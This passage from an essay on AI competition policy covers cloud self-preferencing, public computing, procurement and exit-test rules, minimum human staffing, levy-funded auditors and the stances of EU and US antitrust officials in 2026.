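Gail Slater, former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, worries that a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI through prices, bundling or better access to computing (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*). A rule against this would need constant monitoring, though officials could automate much of it with the identical test requests described earlier.

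Stopping a provider from keeping its best model to itself is harder. A duty to sell the model on equal terms would solve that, but it could be dangerous if the model has strong hacking abilities, as Claude Mythos Preview does. Lawmakers could limit the duty to models that a provider already sells widely.

Competition measures push AI prices down, which may also make human work disappear faster. But the economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, whom Bologa quotes, point out that market power can also hurt displaced workers, by lowering their wages while making them pay more for AI. They call this "a double harm".

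### Keeping alternatives available

A government could own computing capacity and use it to run models for schools, courts and small businesses. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million public supercomputer in Bristol, in 2025. The EU plans to raise €20 billion for large AI computing centres. The Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) describes European efforts to rely less on American technology companies, partly out of fear that the Trump administration could use that reliance as a threat.

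Public money cannot match private spending. The EU's €20 billion is only a few per cent of the roughly $895 billion that Anthropic alone has promised to spend. But a fallback can be useful without being as good as the best model. If an open-weight model is good enough for routine letters, an office that can run it on public computers is less exposed to a price rise.

Governments can also pay to develop models. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model whose training data and methods are also public. It was well behind the leading commercial models and will fall further behind unless Switzerland keeps paying for new versions. A narrower tool such as Canada's GCtranslate can be more practical, though the translators have not regained the work they lost.

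People also need somewhere to find and download open-weight models. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for this, for $12.93 billion. Bologa reports that the Justice Department is asking whether the deal could tie developers to Nvidia's chips. EU officials normally review a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in EU sales, and Hugging Face's annual revenue is only $150 million. Lowering that threshold would let them examine more deals like this, but it would delay many harmless ones and make start-ups harder to sell. They could instead review purchases of small companies only when many others rely on those companies.

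#### Purchasing rules

Governments can change what they buy without passing a competition law. One rule would require officials to compare offers at the full price charged after any free period. Suppose one provider offers a free year and then charges $600,000 a year, while a rival charges $350,000 a year from the start. The free offer is cheaper in the first year, but over three years it costs $1.2 million and the rival's costs $1.05 million. American purchasing rules have long suggested a similar remedy for "buying in", or bidding low to win a contract and recovering the loss later. They suggest fixing the price of later years before signing the first contract.

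Another rule would require agencies to have an exit plan and test it, for example by doing a day's real work once a year with another model or with no AI at all. An EU law that took effect in January 2025 already requires banks and insurers to have and test such plans for outside technology that supports critical functions. In April 2025, White House guidance directed federal agencies to protect themselves against dependence on one AI supplier, partly by asking about portability and prices. The health department still planned a contract without inviting other bids, which suggests that advice without a practical test achieves little.

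Exit tests take staff time, and the paperwork could favour large suppliers, which have bigger legal departments. A government could limit both problems by testing only services that the public cannot do without.

### Keeping people who can do and check the work

A minimum staffing rule would require an organisation to keep some people who can work without AI. The closest comparison is with airlines. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged, but did not require, airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover from trouble. American airline pilots must, however, make three take-offs and landings every 90 days to keep flying passengers, and they can do so in a simulator.

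Suppose a government agency employs 200 people to assess benefit claims, and AI takes over most of the work. Keeping a tenth of the team assessing real claims, so that they maintain their skills, would cost $1.6 million a year for 20 people at $80,000 each. The original payroll was $16 million, so the agency would still save $14.4 million a year before paying for AI. It could also compare the 20 people's decisions with the AI's to find mistakes.

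If the AI failed, 20 people could not do the work of 200. But if each could train three recruits in six months, the agency would have 80 trained people by then and could have 200 within a year. If it had no trained people left, it would first have to find teachers.

An agency that kept all 200 people and gave them AI could have each person work without it a tenth of the time. That would also cost $1.6 million in salaries. More people would keep some skill, but none would get as much practice as the 20 who worked without AI full-time.

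Staffing rules can remain in force after they stop being useful. Some American railways kept firemen on diesel locomotives, which have no fire to tend, long after steam engines had gone. A rule could avoid this by requiring a result instead of a number of jobs. For example, it could require that the agency be able to process its most urgent claims for a week without AI. Officials could then drop the requirement if nobody would suffer from a long interruption.

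A private company that keeps staff who can work without AI might have higher costs than competitors that keep none. A rule covering every translation office in a country would remove this disadvantage against domestic competitors, but not against foreign ones. Practice without AI can also harm the people an organisation serves. For example, a hospital that required doctors to perform some colonoscopies without AI might miss some growths. Doctors could instead practise on recorded examinations, much as pilots train in simulators.

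#### Independently funded auditors

Auditors need enough money and access to examine a provider without depending on it. If the provider chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. A government could instead choose the auditors itself and pay them from a levy on AI companies. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, funded mainly by fees on those companies.

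A levy of 0.05% on Anthropic's revenue, at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, would raise $34 million. That would pay for 170 auditors at $200,000 each, and more if other providers contributed. The companies could still hire away the best auditors, and they might resist showing outsiders their code. Secure rooms and confidentiality rules would help with access, but a government would probably have to accept losing some auditors after a few years.

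Support for compulsory checks is growing. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Inspectors who test for dangerous abilities could also check whether a provider sold below cost or gave rivals worse service, but they would need legal access to its accounts and service records, because the tests would not reveal either practice.

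### Where competition officials stood in late 2026

Ribera told a conference on 8 December that AI and cloud computing were priorities and that "more investigations are on the way". According to The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026), the Commission singled out Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services partly because they lock in customers, and saw the companies' heavy spending on AI as a competitive advantage. RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026) reported that Ribera had said in September that the EU must keep its rules for technology companies even if they cause conflict with other countries.

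None of these statements was about AI prices. The DMA has no rule against selling below cost, so officials would have to bring a predatory pricing case under Article 102.

Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's antitrust chief also thinks rivalry among AI companies already limits the danger, though she raised concerns about the need to regulate them. The discussion was partly about AI safety, so she may have had dangerous models in mind more than prices. Her view is consistent with recent price cuts and customers' willingness to switch suppliers, but it gives little reassurance to people who lose their work to AI.

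American officials were more concerned with AI companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for one so that competitors could agree to slow AI development for safety reasons. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. He worried that regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption let established companies cooperate. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

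Others in Washington were more open to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Some senators tried to add one to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). A senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether those collaborations were a problem. But the Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

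An exemption could affect competition even if it did not mention prices. The invented provider spends $2 billion developing each model. If it and its main rivals agreed to halve their development spending, each could save about $1 billion per model while charging the same price, and customers would get weaker models. Lawmakers could limit the harm by allowing agreements only on specific safety measures, under public supervision and for a fixed period.

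American agencies may also struggle with a complicated pricing case. Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* reports that both the FTC and the Justice Department have lost experienced staff. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, a Supreme Court decision has also left the FTC as answerable to the White House as the Justice Department is. Whether the FTC pursues an AI company may therefore depend more on who is president.
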